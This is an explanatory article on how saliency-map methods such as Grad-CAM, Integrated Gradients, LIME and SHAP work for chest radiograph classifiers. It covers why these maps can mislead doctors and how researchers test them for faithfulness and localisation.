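# Saliency maps in medical image analysis: how they fail on adversarial inputs and how they make a model look better or worse than it is

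## Saliency maps and what they are asked to do in the clinic

A saliency map is a heat map laid over a medical image to show which parts of the image influenced a model's prediction, with warm colours marking the most influential parts. Doctors may see these maps beside the output of an image classifier, a program that scores a scan or radiograph for each disease it covers. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a prediction directly from those numbers. Heat maps are a common way to try to explain the prediction, but a map can look convincing when the prediction is wrong or odd when it is right.

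### From a radiograph to a flag

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network, which detects small visual patterns in the image and combines them layer by layer. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. Each network returns 14 scores, one per finding. The running example is the score for atelectasis, the collapse of part or all of a lung.

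DenseNet-121 first produces a raw score *z*, which can be any number, positive or negative. A fixed formula, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), turns it into a value between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 gives 0.50, and a raw score of 0.85 gives 0.70. Engineers call *p* a probability, but it need not be the patient's chance of having the disease. Most radiographs in the collection show no atelectasis, so Chapagai and colleagues gave each positive example eight times the weight of a negative one during training, which pushes *p* upward. If the network had fitted that weighted data perfectly, a *p* of 0.70 would correspond to atelectasis in only about 23 of 100 such patients. Jones Ortega, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs*, likewise declined to read their networks' raw scores as calibrated clinical probabilities.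 (In a calibrated model, 70% of the cases with a score of 0.70 have the disease.)

A threshold turns the probability into a yes or a no. With a threshold of 0.65, for example, the network flags an image at 0.70 but not one at 0.60. Chapagai and colleagues set each finding's threshold on separate validation images, aiming for the best balance between precision (the share of flags that are correct) and sensitivity (the share of diseased cases that the network flags).

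Performance is usually summarized by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. DenseNet-121 reached 0.83 for atelectasis on NIH test images. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) cites an AUC of 0.93 as state of the art on CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford.

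A model can have a respectable AUC and still raise many wrong flags. DenseNet-121 averaged an AUC of 0.847 over its 14 findings, but only 35.8% of the 19,862 flags it raised on NIH test images were right. Most findings are rare, so even if only a small fraction of healthy images score above the threshold, they can outnumber the diseased ones. Some of the "wrong" flags are probably real disease missing from the labels, which software extracted from radiology reports. Even so, a doctor who sees a flag from such a model has good reason to want a second piece of evidence, and the flag usually comes with a heat map.

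### Four jobs for one picture

The most widely used method, Grad-CAM, builds a coarse heat map from the network's last feature maps, which are grids showing where in the image each learned pattern appears. It weights each grid by its gradient, which measures how strongly an output's score responds to that grid. Each output has its own heat map, so the same radiograph yields one for atelectasis and another for fluid around the lung.

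People want different things from a saliency map. The simplest is help in locating disease. A doctor looks at the highlighted area and expects to find, for example, the collapsed lung there. For that purpose, it hardly matters how the network reached its score as long as the map highlights the right place, but often it doesn't. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a comparison of seven saliency methods on ten conditions commonly diagnosed on X-ray, in which the maps consistently did worse than radiologists.

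Saliency maps are also used to reassure people that a model behaves as it should. *Capsule Neural Networks with Bayesian Optimization for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection* calls Grad-CAM the de facto standard for medical images and uses it to validate the final model's behaviour on test data. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*, however, quotes the researchers from the seven-method comparison, who think the maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. According to Barbosa and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to give users enough information to interpret the output, but it does not prescribe saliency maps or any other particular technique.

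Developers also use maps to expose shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data without being signs of the disease, such as a hospital's marker or a chest tube. *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification* (2026) warns that high accuracy is not enough if the model relies on scanning artefacts, the patient's outline or the background. A strange-looking map is valuable here because it can reveal a shortcut, and developers use it to judge the whole model rather than one patient's case.

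The most demanding use of saliency maps is flagging individual errors. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) lists as a clinical requirement that doctors should be able to verify a prediction, and catch a mistaken one, by judging whether the explanation makes sense to them. This can work only if the maps for wrong predictions tend to look different from the maps for right ones, which nothing in the way the maps are made guarantees.

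### Plausibility, faithfulness and localisation

A map can be good in three separate respects, and the four jobs lean on them unequally.

*Plausibility* is how closely a map matches where a medical expert would look. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) gives the example of pneumonia, for which a plausible map highlights the parts of the lungs where a radiologist would expect signs of the disease.

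*Faithfulness* is how accurately a map reflects what the model used. No expert can judge this by eye, because it concerns the network and not the anatomy.

*Localisation* is how well the highlighted area matches the region an expert marked as diseased. Researchers mainly measure it in two ways. They record a hit if the map's hottest point falls inside the marked region, or they calculate intersection over union, which is the area the map and the marking share divided by the total area they cover.

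Authors use the term "plausibility" differently. *Evaluating Explainability* scores it by intersection over union with expert labels, which makes it nearly the same as localisation. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) ties it to the user's understanding of the model, so it varies with the user's knowledge and biases. Plausibility and localisation are worth keeping separate because the map for a false alarm can look entirely plausible even though there is no disease to locate.

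The running case shows how the three separate:

- Plausible but badly localised: the collapse is at the base of the left lung and the heat lies at the base of the right. A radiologist would check both places for atelectasis, but only one of them is diseased.
- Faithful but implausible: the network has learned to recognise a hospital's marker in the corner of the film, and the map puts its heat on the marker. The map looks absurd and is correct about the network.
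- Plausible but unfaithful: the same network relies on the same marker, but the map spreads its heat over the lungs. *A Theoretical Framework* singles out this combination as the one that can deceive, since the user comes to believe in a rationale that the model does not follow.

A map can localise a finding well without being faithful, and an enlarged heart is an easy example to picture. The heart is large and sits in roughly the same place in every chest radiograph, so a map that lit up the middle of every image would score well whatever parts of the image the network had used. DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM maps hit the marked region for 96.4% of enlarged hearts in the NIH images. For pleural thickening, a subtler change in the lining of the lung, the figure on radiographs from Hanoi was 5.3%. Because the heart is such an easy target, the high hit rate is only weak evidence that the heart maps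 are faithful, though it does not show that they are unfaithful.

### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered, slightly and usually invisibly to people, to change a model's prediction or its saliency map. An attacker can target either one without the other. They might turn off the atelectasis flag without moving the map's highlighted area, or move the highlighted area to the shoulder while barely changing the score.

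The review *AI-based radiodiagnosis using chest X-rays* lists several earlier attacks on the predictions of pneumonia and COVID-19 classifiers. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) included human readers in its tests. *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2024) examined the saliency maps themselves.

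Zhang and colleagues tested whether alterations to radiographs were invisible by asking experts to identify the altered images. The experts were right less than 44.8% of the time.

Researchers often use the structural similarity index (SSIM) to measure how much a saliency map has changed. SSIM compares two images window by window on average brightness, contrast and pattern, multiplies the three results, and averages the products over all the windows. A value of 1 means the maps are identical, and values near 0 mean they share little structure. SSIM measures only how closely two maps resemble each other, so two equally misleading maps can have an SSIM of 1.

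### False reassurance and misplaced doubt

A model's prediction can be right when its saliency map looks wrong, and vice versa. In the chest radiograph study *Fool Me Once?* (2024), three expert radiologists judged the two separately, rating the clinical correctness of each explanation on a seven-point scale. Reducing that scale to "right" and "wrong" gives four combinations of prediction and map.

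| | Map looks right | Map looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction right** | Justified trust: atelectasis is present and the heat lies on it | **Misplaced doubt**: atelectasis is present, but the heat lies on the shoulder |
| **Prediction wrong** | **False reassurance**: there is no atelectasis, but the heat lies neatly at the lung base | Useful warning: there is no atelectasis and the heat lies on a marker |

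A map helps catch errors only if most cases fall into the "justified trust" or "useful warning" cells. In the other two cells, the doctor would have been better off without the map.

Neither misleading cell is rare. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly the heat concentrated on the chest region, and DenseNet-121's wrong flags scored about as well as its right ones. This is a crude test of plausibility because heat anywhere in the chest raises the score, so a radiologist might still have found some of those maps odd. The evidence for misplaced doubt is more direct. Among the marked findings that DenseNet-121 correctly flagged at Stanford, the map's hottest point fell outside the radiologists' outline in 31% of cases. For the transformer, the figure was 85%. Some of those points will have landed close enough to the outline to satisfy a reader, so the share of maps that would cause doubt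 is probably lower.

The same distinction applies to a whole model. Good-looking maps can give false reassurance about a poor model, and bad-looking maps can cast misplaced doubt on a good one. A model counts as good only if it works on patients from other hospitals, because a shortcut can raise the AUC at the hospital that supplied the training data.

The two networks in the running case show how misplaced doubt could arise at this level. Their AUCs for atelectasis were almost equal, at 0.83 and 0.82, and both ranked cases well at the outside hospitals. But on 520 findings from Stanford, the hottest point fell inside the marked region 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. A buyer who compared the two networks by their maps would think the transformer was much worse. The gap more likely comes from Grad-CAM, which is poorly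 suited to transformers. Its results for the transformer agreed only weakly with those of two other explanation methods, which agreed fairly well with each other.

Saliency maps can influence which model researchers choose. In the bone tumour study by Jones Ortega and colleagues, ConvNeXt-Tiny had the highest accuracy, 87.9%, but they chose EfficientNet-B3 for the next stage of their analysis. It also classified well, and its maps overlapped the tumours far more often. The choice may have been sensible, but overlap alone cannot show that it was, and they acknowledge that their map analysis measures spatial correspondence rather than faithfulness.

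Saliency maps can give false reassurance about a model when its threshold does not suit a new hospital. DenseNet-121, with its threshold tuned at the NIH, caught about 1 of the 121 cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at Stanford, although its AUC for oedema there was still above 0.82. Even faithful maps could not have exposed this failure, because the threshold is not used to compute them.

### How widely researchers use the maps

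Among studies that try to explain their models at all, heat maps dominate. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 cancer-imaging studies published between 2017 and 2024. In 305 of them the researchers relied on post hoc methods, which they apply to a model after training, and 163 of those 305 (53.4%) used visual explanations such as heat maps. Grad-CAM is the usual choice. It accounted for 36 of the 76 uses of an explanation method that *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* counted, and it appeared in 20 of the 51 studies with clinicians that Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*

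Those shares overstate how common maps are in medical imaging as a whole, because the three reviews included only studies with some form of explanation. Reviews without that filter give lower figures. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, 40 of 213 studies (18.8%) used any explanation method. In *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, 47 of 127 did, and 31 of those 47 used Grad-CAM. An even smaller proportion of bedside studies showed explanations to clinical users. Only two of the 20 studies in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* did so, and 15 never mention explainability.

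Researchers often present saliency maps without checking them. Fotopoulos and colleagues found no validation of the explanations in 178 of their 371 studies (48%), and where researchers did validate them, they mostly asked experts or users for an opinion. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* reports measurements designed for such maps in four of 32 studies. Ud Din and colleagues found that 33 of their 51 studies explicitly measured clinicians' trust, while six explicitly tested safety, for instance by checking whether doctors went along with predictions that the researchers knew to be wrong.

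## How the maps are computed and displayed

Checking a saliency map requires knowing what its numbers mean, which depends on the method. Some common methods measure how strongly the model's score for a finding would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Others divide the score among the parts of the image, or estimate what the score would be with some parts hidden. Displaying the numbers as colours involves further choices. In the formulas below, *x* is the image, *x*ᵢ is one of its pixels and *z* is the raw score for one finding, such as atelectasis.

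### Gradient maps

The simplest saliency map treats the network as if it were a weighted sum. In a true weighted sum, each pixel's value counts towards the score with a fixed weight, and the weights show directly which pixels matter. A neural network is far more complicated, but for images very close to a given one its score behaves almost like a weighted sum. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the weights of that approximation as the map:

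*M*ᵢ = |∂*z*/∂*x*ᵢ|

The derivative ∂*z*/∂*x*ᵢ, or gradient, is the change in the score per unit increase in pixel *i* while all other pixels stay the same. The vertical bars remove the sign, so the map doesn't show whether increasing a pixel would raise or lower the score. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the pixels, so the map is quick to compute.

For DenseNet-121, it makes little difference whether the software differentiates the raw score *z* or the probability *p*. The gradient of *p* is the gradient of *z* times *p*(1 − *p*), which is the same for every pixel. In networks whose class probabilities must sum to 100%, the two maps can differ because the probability of one class also rises when the scores of the others fall.

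A gradient map shows which pixels would change the model's score the most if they were altered slightly. These are not necessarily the pixels that produced the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the difference with the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which climbs from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2, the output is 1 entirely because of *x*, yet the gradient is 0. Similarly, if a lung on a radiograph has collapsed so completely that a slightly fainter shadow would not change the score, the map may leave that lung dark, and a doctor may doubt the model's correct finding.

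Integrated Gradients, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, compares the image with a neutral baseline image *x*′, often a black one. The software blends gradually from the baseline to the real image and averages the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*z*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

Here *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image, and 20 to 300 evaluations of the network are usually enough. For the function above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the values Integrated Gradients gives the pixels add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score, so each value shows how its pixel contributed to that difference.

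Any pixel that matches the baseline gets a value of 0, so the choice of baseline creates a blind spot. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that when 0 stands for black, a map multiplied by the pixel values can never highlight a black ball on a white background. In a pneumothorax, air escapes into the space around the lung and looks almost black on the film, so a black baseline plays down the area a radiologist would examine. *When Explanations Lie*, a tutorial on chest radiographs from the MICCAI Educational Challenge, uses a mid-grey baseline by default, which moves the blind spot to mid-grey tissue.

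Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients with axioms, or conditions that any fair division of the score should meet, and argued that only their method met a certain set of them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and it gives four new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients meets. The axioms concern how to divide the score once someone has picked a baseline, so they don't rule out a poor one.

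Gradient maps also tend to look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues followed the gradient for one pixel while they added noise too faint for a person to see. The network went on classifying the image correctly, but the gradient swung sharply. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of *n* noisy copies of the image:

*M̂*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *M*(*x* + noise)

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the image's range of values worked well on their photographs, and that averaging over more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. The resulting map shows which pixels have a large gradient on average across images close to the original. It looks cleaner, but they had no ground truth and judged the maps by eye. They also noted that the speckle may be real, with scattered pixels central to the network's decision. If so, smoothing makes the map more plausible but less faithful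 to the network. Maps called SmoothGrad can also differ in content, because the original formula averages signed gradients, which can cancel out, while the version in the MICCAI Educational Challenge tutorial removes the signs first.

### Hiding regions and dividing up the score

Hiding a region and running the network again tests more directly whether that region matters. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), hides many regions at once. It divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, then makes many copies with random superpixels greyed out and records the network's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the output from which superpixels are visible, with copies closer to the original counting for more in the fit. A superpixel's weight estimates how much the output would fall if it were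 hidden, assuming that the superpixels' effects add up.

LIME can highlight only the regions, called superpixels, into which it first divides the image. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines this dependence for scanned pages. Some features don't belong to any region. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, which no set of superpixels can explain. A classifier that recognised a hospital by the overall contrast of its films would pose the same problem, and the map might still highlight the lungs.

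Hiding parts of an image can also lower the score merely because the network has never seen such an image, as Sundararajan and colleagues warn about these tests in general. For each LIME map in the running case, Chapagai and colleagues made 1,000 altered copies of the image and filled the hidden regions with zeros. A chest image with blank patches looks like nothing in the training data.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, explains how the prediction for this image comes to differ from the average prediction. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Suppose the software reveals the features of the image (its pixels or regions) one at a time, and notes how much the expected prediction changes when feature *i* appears. The Shapley value *φ*ᵢ is the average of that change over every possible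 order:

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*N* − |*S*| − 1)!/*N*!] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

*N* is the number of features, the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the expected prediction when only the features in *S* are known. Even 20 regions have more than a million subsets, so the software approximates the sum. Many approximations treat the features as independent, although neighbouring pixels on a radiograph are closely related. The approximations also need a set of background images to represent the average. Chapagai and colleagues used 50 radiographs from the NIH, so their SHAP maps for patients in Hanoi partly reflect how films from Hanoi differ from films from the NIH.

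Two well-founded methods can disagree even on a simple problem. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit for the output to the first number, while the Shapley value splits it equally between the two. The researchers call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective, and a radiologist comparing two heat maps of the same film has no better basis for choosing between them.

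Vision transformers need their own saliency methods. They relate image patches to one another through attention weights, which determine how much information each patch takes from the others. These weights can be displayed as a map, but Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object in *AttnLRP* that the weights are not specific to a class, so atelectasis and fluid around the lung would get the same map. AttnLRP starts from the score for one class and passes it backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides every unit's share among the units that fed into it, until each image patch has a share of the score.

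Ideally, the shares in every layer add up to the same total. This is difficult to maintain at softmax, the function that turns raw attention values into weights that sum to 1. AttnLRP assigns part of the score there to a constant term that belongs to no patch. In a test reported in *HiLRP* (2026), 0.29 of the total remained under this rule, compared with 0.82 under a rule that treats the attention weights as fixed. The AttnLRP rule still localised better on a ViT-B transformer, but better localisation does not necessarily mean that a map explains the score more accurately. Achtibat and colleagues defend the constant term because softmax gives a nonzero output even when all its inputs are zero, and they regard the missing share as accounted for. Chapagai and colleagues tested no transformer-specific method on ViT-B/16.

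### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Convolutional networks allow a shortcut, because their last layers still keep track of position. For a 320-pixel radiograph, DenseNet-121 ends with 1,024 feature maps, or channels, each a grid of 10×10 cells. Write *A*ₖ(*u*,*v*) for the value of channel *k* in the cell at position (*u*,*v*). The network averages each channel over the whole grid, multiplies each average by a weight *w*ₖ that it learned for atelectasis, and adds everything up. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, applied the same weights to the individual cells and called the result a class activation map:

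*M*(*u*,*v*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*u*,*v*)

Each cell of the map holds the evidence for or against the finding at that position. The method works only if the averages feed directly into the weighted sum, so Zhou, Khosla and colleagues had to rebuild and retrain several well-known networks, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

Grad-CAM removes the restriction. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the learned weight with the average gradient of the score with respect to the channel, which engineers can compute for any convolutional network. With *H* and *W* for the height and width of the grid:

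*α*ₖ = (1/*HW*) Σᵤ,ᵥ ∂*z*/∂*A*ₖ(*u*,*v*)

*L*(*u*,*v*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ(*u*,*v*))

The first line measures how much the score depends on each channel. The second adds up the weighted channels in each cell and sets negative totals to zero. A Grad-CAM map therefore shows where the channels that raise the score are active. This is related to how much the score would drop if each region were hidden, but the two can be quite different. Selvaraju and colleagues hid patches of 2,510 photographs and compared the resulting drops in score with Grad-CAM. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The earlier methods they tried had lower correlations.

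### Why the map is no check on the score

In a network such as DenseNet-121, the class activation map and the score consist of the same numbers. With *b* for the bias, a constant that the network adds at the end, the score is

*z* = *b* + Σₖ *w*ₖ × (1/*HW*) Σᵤ,ᵥ *A*ₖ(*u*,*v*)

Subtract *b*, multiply by *HW*, and change the order of the two sums so that the one over cells comes first:

*HW*(*z* − *b*) = Σᵤ,ᵥ Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*u*,*v*) = Σᵤ,ᵥ *M*(*u*,*v*)

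The inner sum is the class activation map, so its cells add up to *HW*(*z* − *b*). For DenseNet-121, *HW* is 100. If the bias *b* is 0 and the raw score *z* is 0.85, the cells sum to 85.

In this type of network, the gradient for channel *k* is *w*ₖ/*HW* in every cell, so Grad-CAM is the class activation map with its negative cells set to zero and the rest divided by *HW*. Chapagai and colleagues confirmed this on eight radiographs by computing the two maps separately. The class activation map and the rescaled Grad-CAM map differed by at most 0.000015, against a peak value of 31.25.

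The map shows how the score is distributed across the image. It uses the same feature maps and weights that produced the score, so it isn't an independent check that might catch a mistake, as a second radiologist's reading would be. A strong map therefore adds no evidence of disease beyond the high score itself. If the network misclassifies a skin fold as a collapsed lung, the same numbers that raise the score also highlight the fold on the map.

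The map shows how the score is distributed across the image. A total of 85 could come from a single cell or from 100 cells with 0.85 each, and the score would be the same. Whether the position of the heat helps to tell right flags from wrong ones doesn't follow from the algebra and has to be tested.

The exact sum holds only for networks that average their feature maps and then take a weighted sum. ViT-B/16 has no such averaging step. Its Grad-CAM maps still come from the network's own internal values, so they are not an independent check on its predictions either.

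### What Grad-CAM leaves out

A small example shows what happens to evidence against a finding. Suppose a network has two channels of 2×2 cells, with weights of +1 and −1 and a bias of 0. Channel 1 responds to signs of atelectasis and channel 2 to signs against it. In the first image, channel 1 is 4 in the top-left cell, channel 2 is 2 in the top-right cell, and all other values are 0. The channel averages are 1 and 0.5, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In the second image, the top-right cell of channel 2 rises to 8 and nothing else changes.

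| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, top left | 4 | 4 |
| Channel 2, top right | 2 | 8 |
| Score *z* | 0.5 | −1 |
| Probability *p* | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Class activation map, top row | 4, −2 | 4, −8 |
| Sum of the class activation map | 2 | −4 |
| Grad-CAM, top row | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the network flags the first image but not the second, yet the two Grad-CAM maps have identical values, so no display setting could distinguish them. The full class activation map differs between the images, and its values sum to four times the score in both cases, as the identity requires.

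Negative evidence disappears completely only when it outweighs the positive evidence in the same cell. If channel 2 had also responded in the top-left cell, it would have reduced the heat there.

Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative cells because their maps localised objects less well with those cells included. They worked with photographs of everyday objects, where evidence against "cat" probably belongs to something else in the picture, such as a dog. This argument is weaker for chest radiographs, because a patient can have several findings at once and a normal-looking area may be a good reason to doubt a collapse. Selvaraju and colleagues also proposed a companion map that reverses the sign of the gradients to show the evidence against a class. In the example, its top-right cell would go from 0.5 in the first image to 2 in the second. If a viewer shows only the standard map, a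 doctor cannot see that the second score is lower, or why.

### From numbers to a picture

The most common display setting would hide the difference even in the companion map. Viewers usually rescale each map so that its own maximum gets the hottest colour, so 0.5 and 2 both appear bright red. The MICCAI tutorial warns that weak and strong explanations can look equally intense. The main danger is false reassurance, because faint evidence on a healthy lung becomes a vivid spot. Rescaling also discards the original maximum, which Selvaraju and colleagues used in one localisation test to reject objects that were not in the photograph.

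Rescaling can also make a sound prediction look unsupported. Gradient maps often have a few pixels with extreme values, and if one of them sets the scale, the rest of the map goes almost black. Smilkov and colleagues recommend capping the values at the 99th percentile. A fixed scale for all patients would keep weak maps looking weak, but it would also make correct flags look unsupported when their evidence is diffuse. A map with 0.85 in each of 100 cells would look blank next to one with 85 in a single cell, although both give the same score.

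Many viewers also hide everything below a threshold, but there is no standard cut-off. To draw boxes around objects, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues kept the cells above 20% of the maximum, and Selvaraju and colleagues kept those above 15%. If a hospital's marker reached 18% of the maximum, a 15% cut-off would show it, but a 20% cut-off would hide this shortcut and make the model appear to rely only on the lungs. Both groups then kept only the largest connected area. That suits a photograph of one object, but when disease affects both lungs, it can remove the highlighting from one of them and make a correct prediction look incomplete.

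Some outlines get their precision from the image rather than from the saliency map. Simonyan and colleagues started with the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency and used a segmentation algorithm to extend the region to similarly coloured pixels. On a radiograph, such an outline could closely follow the edge of the lung even if the original map was only scattered points. Multiplying a map by the image has a similar effect, because the product can show an edge that is in the image but not in the map, as Smilkov and colleagues note.

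Each cell of DenseNet-121's 10×10 grid covers a square of 32×32 pixels, which is about 3.5 cm wide on a film that shows 35 cm of the patient from side to side. The software stretches the grid to the size of the radiograph and blends neighbouring values. This produces smooth contours that look like measurements, although the grid contains no such detail. A highlighted area this broad can cover a small nodule by chance and make the map look more precise than it is. The hottest point tends to sit near the middle of a cell, so it may fall outside a thin strip of disease at the edge of the lung even when the right cell is the hottest. The square is also a simplification, because a cell in a deep network draws on a much larger part of the image.

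A coarse grid can make the better of two classifiers look worse. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues compared GoogLeNet, whose final grid has 7×7 cells, with a modified version that has 14×14. The original classified more accurately, leaving the right answer out of its top five for 11.3% of photographs, against 13.2% for the modified version. But when the models also had to locate the object, the original's error was higher, at 49.3% against 43.0%, which they attributed to its coarser grid. Resolution isn't the only factor, since ViT-B/16 has a finer grid (20×20) than DenseNet-121, but its Grad-CAM maps hit the marked regions less often.

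Several methods aim to make the maps sharper. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) describes Layer-CAM, which adds finer maps from earlier layers of the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the coarse map by a detailed gradient-based one. Selvaraju and colleagues, who proposed it, observed that the detailed maps are nearly identical for different classes, so the fine texture in the combined map is little help in explaining why the network chose one finding over another.

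Smilkov and colleagues found that the choice of colours can strongly affect the impression a map makes. The most important choice is how to show negative values. If the viewer ignores the sign, the class activation map of the second image in the 2×2 example is hottest at the top right, at 8 compared with 4, and a doctor would look for the collapse in the area that counted against it. If the viewer shows only positive values, the evidence against a collapse disappears. Two contrasting colours, such as red for and blue against, avoid both problems but are harder to read at a glance. Rainbow scales also distort the map, because a small change in value can turn yellow to red and look like the border of a lesion.

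The viewer must pick a class to explain, and a finding gets a map even when its predicted probability is near zero, as it may be on a healthy radiograph. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. Grad-CAM still located the cat and the dog when they requested those classes. They presented this as a strength of the method, but it also means that a convincing map can accompany a finding with almost no predicted probability. A doctor who sees the map without the probability could easily mistake it for evidence of the finding.

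A doctor can wrongly doubt the network when the map explains a different finding from the one the doctor is checking. Some software explains the highest-scoring finding by default. If a radiograph scores 0.80 for fluid around the lung and 0.70 for atelectasis, a doctor checking the atelectasis flag may see the fluid highlighted and conclude that the network mistook it for atelectasis. Combining findings creates the same problem. Chapagai and colleagues merged "mass" and "nodule" into "lesion" and explained whichever of the two exceeded its threshold by more, so a map labeled "lesion" may leave out the evidence for the other.

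## Testing whether the map depends on the model and lands on the disease

The easiest test of a saliency method requires no doctor or marked images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and computed the map again. The randomized network has learned nothing about the images, so if its map looks much like the original, the original's appearance is not evidence of what the trained network learned. Testing whether the map highlights the disease takes more work because an expert has to mark the disease first.

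### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights either layer by layer, from the output back towards the image until every layer was random, or in a single layer, leaving the others unchanged. In a companion test, they retrained the network on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), they measured the change in the maps with SSIM and two kinds of correlation. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stood out as independent of both the weights and the training data. Guided backpropagation produces a gradient map by discarding negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail from that map.

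Adebayo and colleagues use a weighted sum of two pixels to explain why a gradient map should change when a model's weights are scrambled. The same example can show how Integrated Gradients fails this test. Suppose the bright pixel has the value 10 and the dark one 1, and training has given them weights of 1 and 4. Scrambling changes the weights to 3 and 2. The gradient map consists of the weights, so its hottest spot moves from the dark pixel to the bright one. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline multiplies each weight by its pixel's value, which gives 10 and 4 before scrambling and 30 and 2 afterwards. The bright pixel stays hottest because its brightness outweighs the change in the weights.

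Yet 10 and 4 are exactly what the two pixels contributed to the trained score of 14, so a method can fail the test even though its numbers are right. Failure does prove that a viewer can't tell from the picture whether the network has learned anything, which is a serious problem when doctors judge the picture by eye. A method that turned the weights into random speckle would pass, because the test requires only that the map depend on the weights in some way.

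The test result can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed these tests because its maps highlighted the object that mattered and looked different from the maps of a network with random weights. It probably failed the earlier test because an image with one prominent object leaves little else for a map to outline, whatever the weights are. A result from everyday photographs may therefore not hold for radiographs, so the test has to be repeated on the clinical task.

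### Eight methods on chest radiographs

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) did this with two public collections, one of 10,675 radiographs with outlines of pneumothorax and one of 14,863 with boxes around pneumonia. They trained two convolutional networks, InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121, and applied eight saliency methods. Most are methods already described or combinations of them. The new one is XRAI, which starts from Integrated Gradients and builds its map from whole regions of the image, adding the most influential first.

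To score localisation, they treated every pixel of a map as a separate prediction of disease. At each cut-off, precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marked area, and recall is the share of the marked area that the map highlights. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is 1 for a perfect map. For a random map, it is roughly the fraction of the image that the marked area covers, which is small for most cases of pneumothorax.

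They compared the maps with two alternatives. One was a network trained on the marked areas to locate the disease (U-Net for pneumothorax and RetinaNet for pneumonia). The other was the average of all the marked areas in the training and validation images, which is the same for every patient.

| AUPRC | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
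| Average of earlier markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
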